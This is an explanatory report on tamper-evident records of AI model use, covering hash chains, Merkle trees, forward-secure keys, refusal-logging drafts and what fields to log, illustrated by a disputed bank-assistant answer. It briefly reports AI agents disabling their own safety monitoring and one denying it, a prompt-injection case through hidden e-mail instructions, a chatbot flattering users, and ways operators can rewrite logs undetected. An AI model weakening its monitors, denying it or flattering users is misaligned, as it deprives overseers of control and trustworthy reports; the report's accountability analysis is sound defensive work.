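# Tamper-evident records of AI model use: accountability after the fact and the cost to privacy

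## What an inference record is and whom it must convince

An inference record is a stored entry about one use of an AI model. It contains the user's prompt, the model's answer, the model version, the safety filter results and the time, or short fingerprints of these. A record is tamper-evident if outsiders can detect that someone altered or deleted it. Companies that run AI models commonly keep logs for billing and tracing faults, but few of these logs are tamper-evident.

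Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant that answers questions about mortgages. The bank rents the model from a provider, the company that runs it. A customer complains that eight months ago the assistant told her she could repay her loan early without a fee. She did so, and the bank charged her one. The bank looks up the conversation and produces a log entry in which the assistant warns of the fee. The entry may well be genuine, but the bank wrote the log, keeps it on its own machines and would lose money if it supported her complaint. An employee with the right password could have changed the entry in a minute. The customer has a screenshot, but she could have forged it just as easily. An ombudsman with no reason to believe one side over the other cannot settle the dispute from these two documents.

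Similar disputes have already reached tribunals. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a survey of how organisations respond to AI incidents, recounts that Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Unlike the bank in the example, Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had given misleading information, so the tribunal had to decide who was responsible for it. Chat transcripts have also served as evidence in court. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point to *United States v. Rinderknecht*, where an affidavit cited the defendant's queries to ChatGPT, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the plaintiffs submitted whole conversations to show that the product was defective. They argue that the authenticity of a transcript in such cases depends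 on seized devices, later admissions or an assumption that nobody altered the platform's logs.

Asking the model again would not help the ombudsman. Outputs vary from run to run, so the guarantee for AI agents in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) covers what a system logged at the time, not what a repeat run produces. The provider may also have changed the model without changing its name. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) reviewed the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving systems in April 2026 and found none that offered customers a portable record of the full path behind a particular answer.

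### The basic terms

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output; the customer's question about the fee and the assistant's reply make up one inference. A filter decision is the outcome of a safety check, which can allow, refuse or alter a request or an answer, or send it to a person. For example, the bank's filter might cut a sentence of financial advice from a reply before the customer sees it. *Countermind* (2025), a security design, specifies a log entry for such decisions with the scores of each check and the final verdict, and blocks a request if the system cannot write the entry.

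A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. If the bank had given the ombudsman a hash of the reply that day, it could not now pass off an edited reply as the original, because the edited text would produce a different hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the provider signs each record, the ombudsman can confirm that a record came from the provider, but the provider could also sign a false record.

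A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing them. The owner can reveal the data later, and others can check them against the value. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI providers, has the provider publish a hash of its model, which ties the provider to that model while keeping the model secret. An append-only log lets its operator add entries but not remove or reorder them. A bound ledger with numbered pages is a paper version, since tearing out page 40 leaves a gap between 39 and 41.

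A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's owner. A provider could run its logging program inside one so that its own administrators could not change an entry before it reached the disk. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software is running in a TEE. Before sending a customer's question, the bank could use attestation to check that the provider's server is running the promised logging program.

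### From audit logs to AI records

The cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a log of this kind in 1998, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Their scheme assumes that an attacker may later take over the machine that keeps the log. The machine replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so the attacker cannot read earlier entries, and any change to them can be detected. A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999.

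Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that once an attacker takes over a machine, the attacker controls what it writes from then on. They also wrote that cryptography cannot prevent deletion, and that doing so requires write-once hardware or a paper printout. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody can alter or destroy, and no company can honestly promise that for files on machines it controls. A tamper-evident record can still be altered or destroyed, but the people who rely on it can find out that someone interfered.

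Their scheme assumes the machine can be trusted until the break-in, but the bank's customer suspects the machine's owner. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead treated the log's operator as untrustworthy from the first entry. Outside auditors collect the operator's signed commitments and demand proofs that old entries are still in place and that each new state of the log agrees with earlier ones. Crosby and Wallach kept these proofs small by arranging the hashes in a tree. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype proved the presence of one event with 3 kilobytes, where a simple chain of hashes might need 800 megabytes. They also insisted that "Tamper-evidence requires auditing," since an operator can safely change an entry if they know nobody will ever check it. Vendors of secure logs tend to leave out this condition.

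Certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites to browsers, put the idea into wide use. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that it uses the hash trees Crosby and Wallach describe.

The AI proposals came in quick succession. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025) suggested an "inference ledger", a tree of hashes with one leaf for each inference record, as part of a defence against model theft. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, proposed tamper-evident trails that cover a model's whole life, including who approved each change. In one of their motivating cases, a bank assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank's reviewers have to work out from configuration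 files and e-mail threads which model version and settings were active. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They describe its cryptography as standard.

Conversations differ from the events recorded in older logs. Xing and colleagues note that a user can edit an earlier question, regenerate an answer or delete a whole chat, so a conversation branches, while a classic log only grows at the end. Certificate transparency also works because anyone may read the logs, and few people would accept that for their own chats.

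Practice lags behind the proposals. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, surveyed existing approaches to recording what agents do and found only two with tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for the uses listed in the act and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, observes that the article does not specify which records would settle a given dispute.

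### Integrity, completeness and truth

A record has integrity if it has not changed since someone wrote it. A set of records is complete if nothing is missing. A record is true if it matches what happened. Hashes and signatures mostly provide evidence of integrity, but people often take them as proof of all three.

Each property can fail while the others hold. If a bank employee edits the assistant's reply six months later, integrity fails. If the bank's software never logged the conversation, completeness fails, even though every entry in the log is genuine. If the software logged a warning about the fee that the assistant never gave, the entry was false from the start, and a hash can show only that it hasn't changed since it was hashed. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction, and Zhao cites their standard on assessing risk, which separates occurrence (the recorded events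 happened) from completeness (every event is in the record).

Zhao also gives a short proof that no protection of a log can show that the log is complete. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, an assistant gave three answers and the company logged all three. In the other, it gave four, and the company left out the fourth, which broke the company's rules. The log, its signatures and any copies of its hashes held by outsiders are identical in both histories. Someone who reads only these materials cannot tell which history is real, and so cannot soundly conclude that every answer followed the rules. That conclusion requires a record from someone other than the company, whereas a single authenticated violation is enough to refute it. The proof assumes that the company may omit entries but never invents them, so a company willing to do both would be even harder to check.

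A hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the one before, preserves whatever is written to the log, true or false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with an AI agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. They gave a harness a hash chain and made it falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain worked as designed and passed verification all 28 times.

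Records also go wrong without any dishonesty, so a missing entry is weak evidence of a cover-up. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, discards a reply if the model requests several tools at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one vendor's model, and all 19 records looked orderly. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66 per cent of records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32 per cent when eight did. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) adds that records are hardest to keep complete when a system is under stress. It also describes the opposite error, in which a system records a permission it never managed to deliver, so the log lists an action that may never have taken place.

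Whether a record is true also depends on where the logging happens. Suppose the provider's model wrote "no fee applies" and the bank's filter replaced this with a warning before the reply reached the customer. The two companies' records would then disagree, but each would be true of the point where that company logged the reply. A true record can also contain bad advice. If the assistant was wrong about the fee, the record is valuable to the customer because it preserves the mistake.

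### The parties, and who might falsify the record

| Party | Role | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Asks the question and receives the answer | The customer |
| Deployer | Uses the model in its own product or work | The bank |
| Provider | Runs the model | The AI company behind the assistant |
| Log operator | Stores the entries and publishes signed summaries of the log | The provider, the bank or a contractor |
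| Witness | Checks and countersigns the summaries | An independent firm or institute |
| Monitor | Reads entries to look for wrong ones | A consumer body, or software acting for users |
| Investigator | Uses the record to find out what happened | The ombudsman |

One organisation, usually a provider that runs its own log, often fills several of these roles. Independent parties can also fail. In certificate transparency, outsiders cannot tell whether a monitor deliberately ignored a bad certificate or never saw it, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026).

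How much protection a record needs depends on whom it must convince and whom that reader suspects. Engineers tracing a fault generally trust their own logs. For a company's internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Schneier and Kelsey had an outside intruder in mind. In their design, the machine keeps replacing its keys, which protects whatever it wrote before the break-in.

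An insider is harder to stop because they have legitimate access and perhaps a valid signing key. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a design for groups of robots and AI agents, gives every participant a separate key, so that a malicious message can at least be traced to its sender. A database password shared by a whole department leaves no such trail.

The provider is the most powerful adversary, and so is the bank when it operates the log. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls server logs "self-certifying", since the organisation that produces them also controls the system that could modify them. Such an operator can alter an entry, recompute every later hash and sign the result afresh. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Even the highest level is not enough against a dishonest operator if the only signature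 is the operator's own. A value from the log that someone else received before the dispute limits what the operator can change. The operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the customer and the other to a regulator.

AI agents with write access are a newer concern. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite. An agent may also interfere without an attacker. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had disclosed that agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it. This case involved monitoring rather than an archive of records, but an agent with permission to edit its own log would have the same opportunity to interfere.

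### One answer among 2.4 billion

The provider behind the bank's assistant also serves many other deployers. Suppose it handles 10 million requests a day, or about 116 a second. It would have processed about 2.4 billion requests in the eight months since the customer asked about the fee. The 80 million events in Crosby and Wallach's test would cover eight days of its traffic. The ombudsman needs one of those 2.4 billion records and has no legitimate reason to read the rest.

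That record may no longer exist. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) sketches a smaller case, in which a customer disputes a charge because a support bot got the refund policy wrong, but the provider's logs keep the bot's draft for only thirty days, far less than the eight months here. Even if the provider did keep the record, a hash it publishes today can show only that the record does not change from today onwards. The provider would have had to commit to the record at about the time of the answer, and to do so for all 10 million requests that day, because it could not know which one a customer would later dispute.

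## Choosing what to record

The provider has to choose what goes into a record before anyone knows what a dispute will be about. If it leaves out the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model before every conversation), nobody can add it later. A sensible way to choose the fields is to list the questions an investigator would ask, then identify the data needed to answer them.

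*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of AI incidents into three groups and lists the information that would confirm or rule out a cause in each. System factors, such as flawed training data or a badly written system prompt, affect every user. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the model handled its input, such as overlooking a figure in a table.

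Two of their examples show why recording only the conversation is often not enough. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to xAI, someone had changed the system prompt to direct Grok towards a specific response on a political topic. Users' transcripts would reveal the odd behaviour, but an investigator would need dated copies of the system prompt to find the cause. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI said that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Investigating that requires a change log, a dated list of what the developers altered in each version.

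For the bank's assistant, the questions and fields would look roughly like this:

| Question | Fields that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the customer ask, and what did she receive? | The prompt with earlier messages and any documents the assistant looked up, the answer as delivered, the time |
| Which model answered? | The exact version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are |
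| What instructions did the model have? | The system prompt, or a reference to a stored copy |
| Did a filter step in? | The result of each check, the version of the filter, and the text before and after any change |
| What had changed recently? | A dated change log for the model, prompts and filters |
| Who allowed it? | Approvals and exceptions, with names, reasons and limits |
| What did an agent do? | The tools it called, the values it passed to them, their responses and the permissions it used |

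The record should include the earlier messages because a question like "Can I pay that off early?" means little without them. If the assistant looked up the bank's fee schedule, the record should also include the text it retrieved, because the bank may have edited the page afterward. Ezell and colleagues also want companies to keep reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before it answers. A trace might show that the assistant confused two mortgage products. But the researchers caution that these notes don't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so an investigator can use a trace to decide what to check but can't rely on it as an explanation.

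Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store the complete inputs and outputs of every component by default, but include only a redacted version in the incident report and give investigators the rest on request.

### Settings and approvals

Some fields are the same in millions of records. If a provider copies a 12-kilobyte system prompt into each of 10 million records a day, the copies take up 120 gigabytes a day. In the audit trails that Ojewale and colleagues propose, the software instead writes one entry whenever the configuration changes. An investigator can find the configuration in use when a customer asked a question by looking up the last configuration entry before that time.

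This works only if every change passes through software that writes an entry. If an engineer edits the live prompt by hand during an outage, an investigator using the log will identify the wrong prompt. Adding a 32-byte hash of the current system prompt to each inference record would expose the mismatch and take only 320 megabytes for 10 million records.

Ojewale and colleagues derive their fields from two invented scenarios. In the first, the case of the unsuitable mortgage, a bank further trained a provider's model on old customer service transcripts and released it to some of its customers. Besides the model version and settings, the reviewers need to know how the bank limited the release, whether anyone installed an emergency fix, and who authorised it.

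In the second scenario, a health system uses an assistant to draft visit summaries and follow-up plans, which clinicians are supposed to check. The patient safety office then notices that some patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up, and that in many of these cases a clinician had used the assistant. As at the bank, the office needs to know which version and templates were in use. It also needs to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with hardly any edits. A record of the model's input and output cannot contain those edits, so the health system's own software has to save the final note alongside the draft. The office needs the same fields for visits where nothing went wrong, to tell whether late follow-up was more common with the assistant than without it.

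Most logging tools leave human decisions to e-mail and meeting notes. Ojewale and colleagues record them in the log as three types of entry. An Approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a wider release. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from the usual controls within a set time or scope. An Attestation is a statement someone vouches for, such as that an evaluation is complete. Each entry records the person responsible, their reasons, the model or release it applies to, any limits and the supporting documents.

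Suppose the bank's head of compliance signed a waiver that let the assistant answer questions about fees for 60 days while tests continued. If the customer asked her question on day 75, the waiver had expired and the bank was breaking its own rules. A reviewer could find this by comparing the date of the question with the date the waiver expired. A regulator could also require an Approval before every release, and software could then search for releases without one.

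An approval shows who took responsibility, but that person may have signed without reading the test results. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail records the order of events but not their causes, so the bank would still have to interview its staff. They built a small open-source program to show that the idea is practical, but left how auditors and regulators use such trails for future research.

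### Tool calls by agents

An assistant that only answers questions can mislead a customer. If the bank also lets it make early repayments, it can move her money, and the investigator has more to find out. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. They note that the EU's logging rules prescribe no specific fields for tool calls or delegation.

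Their list separates what an agent could do from what it did. The bank's agent may have tools for reading accounts, sending letters and transferring money, but an investigator needs to know exactly which tools it called, the values it passed to them and the responses it received. The agent's autonomy in practice may also differ from its design, for example if it made a repayment without the clerk's approval that the design requires. The record should also trace the chain of delegation, for example from the customer to the assistant to a separate payments agent, and show whether each call used the customer's permissions or the agent's own.

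Entries also have to make sense to a reader. Agents often operate web pages, and a log might show only that an agent clicked at a certain point on the screen. Pustozerova and colleagues want such events translated into meaningful descriptions, such as a click on the "approve" button. The translation can be wrong, so keeping the raw event as well would be prudent.

An agent's inputs matter as much as its actions. In the EchoLeak case, which Ezell and colleagues analyse, researchers showed that an e-mail with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. If the record left out the e-mail, Copilot would look as if it had malfunctioned on its own. An agent's memory poses a similar problem. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording a version number for stored data that stay fixed and a full copy of any data the agent can write to.

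Pustozerova and colleagues also list the authentication tokens an agent used, which give it access to other systems. An investigator needs to know which token the agent used, but anyone who read a working token in the log could use it too, so it would be safer to record a reference number. They concede that nobody has studied in depth how to balance the forensic value of such extensive logs against storage costs and the duty to collect as little personal data as possible.

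Agents' tasks have many steps, so it matters when each step is recorded. Compliance guidance cited in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* advises recording each event when it happens instead of reconstructing it when the task ends. If entries were written only at the end, an agent that crashed after transferring money might leave no record of the transfer.

### Refusals and other filter decisions

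When a filter blocks a request, there is no answer to store, and outsiders usually cannot check that the refusal took place. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for recording refusals, in response to the harmful images that Grok generated in January 2026. The format is meant to run on SCITT, an architecture for logs of signed statements. The proposal is an individual internet draft, a working document submitted to the body that develops technical standards for the internet, and is not a standard. Version 04 dates from October 2026, and Kamimura knows of no outside implementation.

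The format has four types of entry:

- ATTEMPT: the system received a request. The entry contains a hash of the prompt, and the original prompt must not be stored.
- DENY: the system refused the request. The entry can include a risk category, a score and a reason.
- GENERATE: the system produced content. The entry can include a hash of that content.
- ERROR: the system failed for a technical reason, without deciding to refuse.

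Each outcome (DENY, GENERATE or ERROR) carries the identifier of its attempt. The system must write the ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. Otherwise, an operator could log only the harmless requests, and a request that crashed the filter might leave no trace. With the ATTEMPT already in the log, a missing outcome is visible. In version 04, Kamimura replaced the claim that this order "prevents" selective logging with the weaker claim that it makes selective logging detectable, and only among attempts that reached the log.

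Every attempt must have exactly one outcome, so the totals must agree. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000 requests in a morning, refuses 120, answers 870 and fails on 10:

1,000 attempts = 120 refusals + 870 answers + 10 errors

The totals must be equal, but equal totals don't prove that each attempt has exactly one outcome. If the software logged two answers for one attempt and none for another, the sum would still be 1,000. An auditor therefore has to match the identifiers one by one. An attempt without an outcome may indicate concealment, but it may also be waiting for a human reviewer, or a fault may have damaged the outcome's entry. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the software that read the log silently skipped malformed lines.

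Now an employee deletes the answer about the repayment fee, together with its ATTEMPT:

999 attempts = 120 refusals + 869 answers + 10 errors

The sum is correct again and every remaining attempt has exactly one outcome, so an auditor who applied only this rule would find nothing wrong. Kamimura acknowledges the gap. The original log had 2,000 entries and the altered one has 1,998, so an outsider who had received a commitment to the original entries could detect the deletion. But if the system had never logged the request, no earlier commitment would contradict the log.

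The format also doesn't work well when a filter changes an answer. Suppose the model wrote "no fee applies" and the filter replaced this with a warning. The format has no entry type for an altered answer, so the system would write GENERATE, and the optional hash could be of either the model's text or the text the customer saw. The draft allows extra fields, so the bank could add a hash of each version and the name of the filter. The identifiers of the model and the content policy are optional too. A company could follow the format exactly, and still nobody could tell from its log which model gave an answer or what the answer was.

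Refusal counts can also be misleading. If a user rephrases a forbidden request until the fifth version gets through, the log will contain four refusals and one answer, a refusal rate of 80 per cent, even though the user got what they wanted. An auditor could connect the five attempts only if the log included the optional session or user identifiers. Even a well-documented DENY shows only that the system logged a refusal at a certain time, and Kamimura does not claim that it shows the refusal was correct.

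### Records of staged attacks

In *Refusal Transparency*, another individual internet draft, Sabey (2026) proposes a test for systems that control what agents may do. The operator builds a fresh, isolated copy of the system, runs a published set of attacks on it and signs a report called a refusal digest. For each attack, the digest contains the system's error message, the kinds of event that would have appeared if the attack had succeeded, and the full log of the attempt. Readers can check that none of those events is in the log. The operator must report any successful attack as an "unexpected pass".

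To stop operators from presenting an old test as a new one, the digest includes a number called a seed. The identifiers in the log must follow from the seed by a fixed calculation, so a log from an earlier test will not match a new seed.

At the bank, a digest might show that on Monday night a test copy refused an attempt to change a loan's terms without permission. It would contain nothing about the customer's conversation, because it covers only staged attacks. It also does not cover other attacks or the time between tests. Its main weakness is that the operator both runs the tests and signs the results. Sabey acknowledges that readers have to take the operator's word that the test copy matched the system in use, so a dishonest operator could test a better-protected version. Sabey envisages independent testers who would countersign the results, but the current format does not include them.

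### Four levels of detail

Much of a company's logging follows the defaults of its monitoring tools. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, covers calls to AI models and is still under development. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". Prompts, answers and system instructions are recorded only if a company switches them on, and the documentation warns that they may contain sensitive information. It has no dedicated field for a filter's decision. A bank that accepted the defaults would know when its assistant answered and probably which model it used, but not what it told the customer.

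FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for 2026 from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, suggests but does not require that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when.

The table compares four levels of detail, using the bank's assistant as the example.

| Level | What the bank keeps | Questions it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
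| Counts | Totals of attempts, refusals, answers and errors | Did refusals rise after the bank changed its filter? | What happened to a particular customer? |
| Metadata | Time, conversation number, model version, filter decision, names of tools called | Did this conversation take place, and did a filter step in? | What did the customer ask, and what did the assistant reply? |
| Hashes | Metadata, plus hashes of the prompt, system prompt and answer | Is this copy of the answer identical to the one the bank logged? | What was the answer, if nobody has a copy? |
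| Full content | Metadata, plus the complete text the model received and produced | What did the assistant tell the customer about the fee? | Was the advice right, and did the bank log every conversation? |

A company can choose a different level for each field. The bank could keep its system prompts in full, since they rarely contain customers' data, and store only hashes of the conversations.

Hashes are useful as evidence only when someone has the text. If the customer saved an exact copy of the reply, the ombudsman can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the bank's record. If they match, the bank can no longer claim that it logged a different answer. If the customer only has a screenshot and retypes the reply from it, one curly apostrophe in place of a straight one will produce a completely different hash, so a mismatch would not show that she was lying.

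If nobody kept the reply, the ombudsman has only its hash, a string of 64 letters and digits, and no text to compare it with. Nobody can turn a hash back into text. An outsider may be able to guess a short, predictable prompt and check the guess against its hash, but a reply of a hundred words has far too many possible wordings. The bank might also be hiding the text because it supports the customer, and the hash alone would not reveal this.

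Under Kamimura's format, a prompt can therefore serve as evidence only if someone keeps it outside the record. The program that Ojewale and colleagues built also logs hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview, and their design has such entries point to fuller internal logs under stricter access controls. If the bank deletes those internal logs after thirty days, the audit trail still contains the hash of the reply and passes every integrity check, but the ombudsman cannot find out what the assistant said about the fee.

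## Making later changes detectable

A provider could protect its records by sending an outsider a hash of each record as soon as it writes one. The provider behind the bank's assistant would have to send 10 million hashes a day. Hash chains and Merkle trees condense the whole log into a single 32-byte value, and changing any entry changes that value.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before. If H is the hash function, the value for entry n is:

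C(n) = H(C(n−1), entry n)

Suppose entry 3 is the assistant's statement that no fee applies, and an employee later changes it to a warning. The edited text no longer produces the value C(3) stored in entry 4. The employee can replace that value, but this changes entry 4, which then no longer matches the value stored in entry 5. The employee therefore has to replace the stored value in every later entry, through the end of the log. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

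Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a small open-source library that keeps such a chain for AI workflows. The test program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, with 500 trials of each, and the library detected all 2,000 changes. As Nakrani points out, this result follows from how the chain is constructed. But the test program never rebuilt the rest of the chain after a change, which an operator can do. The library took about 22 microseconds to record an entry. At that speed, one processor core could rebuild the 2.4 billion entries since the customer's conversation in about 15 hours, and the new chain would pass every check.

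The operator can change old entries undetected unless an outsider holds an earlier chain value. Suppose the ombudsman's office receives the latest value every evening. To change the customer's record undetected eight months later, the provider would have to find different entries that produce the value the office already holds, which is not feasible. Nakrani acknowledges that the library does not yet send values to outsiders.

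The newest entry is also vulnerable, because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at the other nine positions but missed those at the last.

Long chains also need long proofs. To show that the customer's entry belongs to today's chain, the provider would have to send a hash for each of the 2.4 billion later entries, about 77 gigabytes. Crosby and Wallach's figure of 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events is calculated the same way, since the proof needs on average 40 million hashes of 20 bytes each. Proof length hardly matters for a short log. *AuditableLLM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain to record updates to a model, which slowed training by 5.7 per cent in the paper's test. A bank could protect its change log in this way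 and let an auditor check the entire chain.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of eight entries, the operator computes the top value as follows:

1. Hash each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Hash neighbouring pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78.
3. Hash those results in pairs: h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78).
4. Hash the last two together: top = H(h1234, h5678).

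Suppose the ombudsman already holds the top value and wants to check entry 3, the reply about the fee. The provider sends the entry with an inclusion proof of three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The ombudsman hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the top value, this exact entry was in the tree when the provider computed that value. The ombudsman does not need the text of the other seven entries.

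The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. It contains four hashes for a log of 16 entries and 20 for a log of about a million.

*RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for version 2.0 of certificate transparency, puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, an operator could present the 64 bytes that make up h1 and h2 as an entry, since their hash, h12, is already in the tree.

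A hash tree also needs a rule for when the number of entries is not a power of two. Laurie and colleagues allow a lopsided tree, so that seven entries split into four and three. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype instead repeats the last hash, so a log of three entries has the same top value as a log of four in which the third entry appears twice. Their recorder also numbers every event, which would reveal the repetition.

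### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers one tree at one moment. The ombudsman also needs to know that today's tree still contains everything from yesterday's. Suppose the provider published a top value on Monday, when the log had six entries, and another on Tuesday, when it had eight:

Monday's top = H(h1234, h56)

Tuesday's top = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))

The consistency proof consists of h1234, h56 and h78. The ombudsman combines h1234 with h56 and checks the result against Monday's value. She then combines h56 with h78, combines h1234 with that result, and checks the final result against Tuesday's value. Both calculations use the same h1234 and h56, so the first six entries must be identical in the two trees. If the provider had edited entry 3 on Monday night, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of h1234 would pass both checks.

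According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one. After a successful check, the ombudsman can discard Monday's value, because Tuesday's value also fixes the same six entries. An outsider who checks regularly therefore needs to keep only the latest value. The provider could still show someone else a different log.

Crosby and Wallach also attached labels to the tree. A bank could flag every entry in which a filter altered an answer, and each point in the tree would carry the flag if anything below it did. When an auditor asks for all flagged entries, the operator can prove the list is complete by showing that the omitted branches carry no flag. The proof covers only entries that someone logged and flagged correctly.

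The labels also let the operator delete old entries openly. The operator removes an unflagged branch but keeps the hash at its head, which shows that the branch contained nothing the operator had to keep. In a test with four million events, Crosby and Wallach deleted everything except the events from one machine, which made up 1.92 per cent of the total. The tree shrank to 2.29 per cent of its former size. Nobody can check the entries in a deleted branch, so auditors have to finish their checks before the deletion.

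### Keys that the machine erases

Hash chains and hash trees do not identify who wrote an entry. Operators use secret keys for that, and keys can be stolen. An intruder who copied a provider's only signing key could write a false log for last month and sign it correctly. Forward security means that a key stolen today does not help anyone forge entries from before the theft.

The scheme that Schneier and Kelsey described works as follows. The machine that keeps the log starts with a secret key, A(0), and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. For each entry, the logging machine:

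1. adds the entry to a hash chain;
2. uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a checksum that nobody can produce without the key, for the latest chain value;
3. hashes the current key to get the next one, A(j+1) = H(A(j));
4. erases the current key.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501. Nobody can reverse a hash, so the intruder cannot recover the key for entry 500 or write a convincing replacement for that entry. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

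The intruder could delete the last hundred entries to make the log appear to end at entry 400. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine writes a closing record when it finishes a log. The intruder cannot forge one after entry 400, because that would take the key for entry 401, which the logging machine has erased. The trusted machine would therefore detect that the log had no valid ending.

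*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first written in 1998) studies this property for secret keys more generally and covers audit logs among other subjects.

A system can also replace its key at fixed intervals instead of after every entry. If the provider replaced its key every hour, an intruder who broke in at 3.40 p.m. could forge any entry written since 3 p.m., which would be about 280,000 entries at the provider's average rate.

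Whoever holds A(0) can compute every key and forge every entry, so if the bank keeps it, the customer still has to trust the bank. Public-key signatures would partly solve this. The provider could create a separate pair of keys for each day, give the ombudsman the public keys in advance and erase each private key at midnight. The ombudsman could then check entries without being able to forge them, but would have to trust the provider to have erased the private keys. If the ombudsman keeps a copy of a tree's top value, it can detect later changes to the entries without relying on the provider to erase anything.

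Almost all modern Linux distributions install journald, a logging system that offers forward-secure logging. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found several vulnerabilities in this feature and traced them to a gap between the cryptographic model and how journald uses it. *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, describes one in which an attacker could alter a protected log file so that some views of it left out existing messages. An investigator who relied on such a view could miss a message that is still in the file. The NVD entry is marked as disputed because the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability.

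### What it costs

The table gives the arithmetic for the provider in the bank's case, with 32-byte hashes and an assumed 10 kilobytes of text per exchange.

| | One day | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10 million | 3.65 billion |
| Hashes in an inclusion proof | 24 | 32 |
| Size of the proof | 768 bytes | 1,024 bytes |
| Hashes of all entries | 320 MB | about 117 GB |
| Text of all exchanges | 100 GB | about 36.5 TB |

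A proof from a day's log of 10 million records needs 24 hashes, because 10 million lies between 2²³ (about 8.4 million) and 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). The customer's proof would take up about a kilobyte, compared with 77 gigabytes for a hash chain. If the provider also stored the hashes higher up the tree, the year's total would double to about 234 gigabytes, still less than 1 per cent of the space the text takes up. The cost of storage is therefore a poor reason to leave the records unprotected, though it is a good reason to consider how much text to keep.

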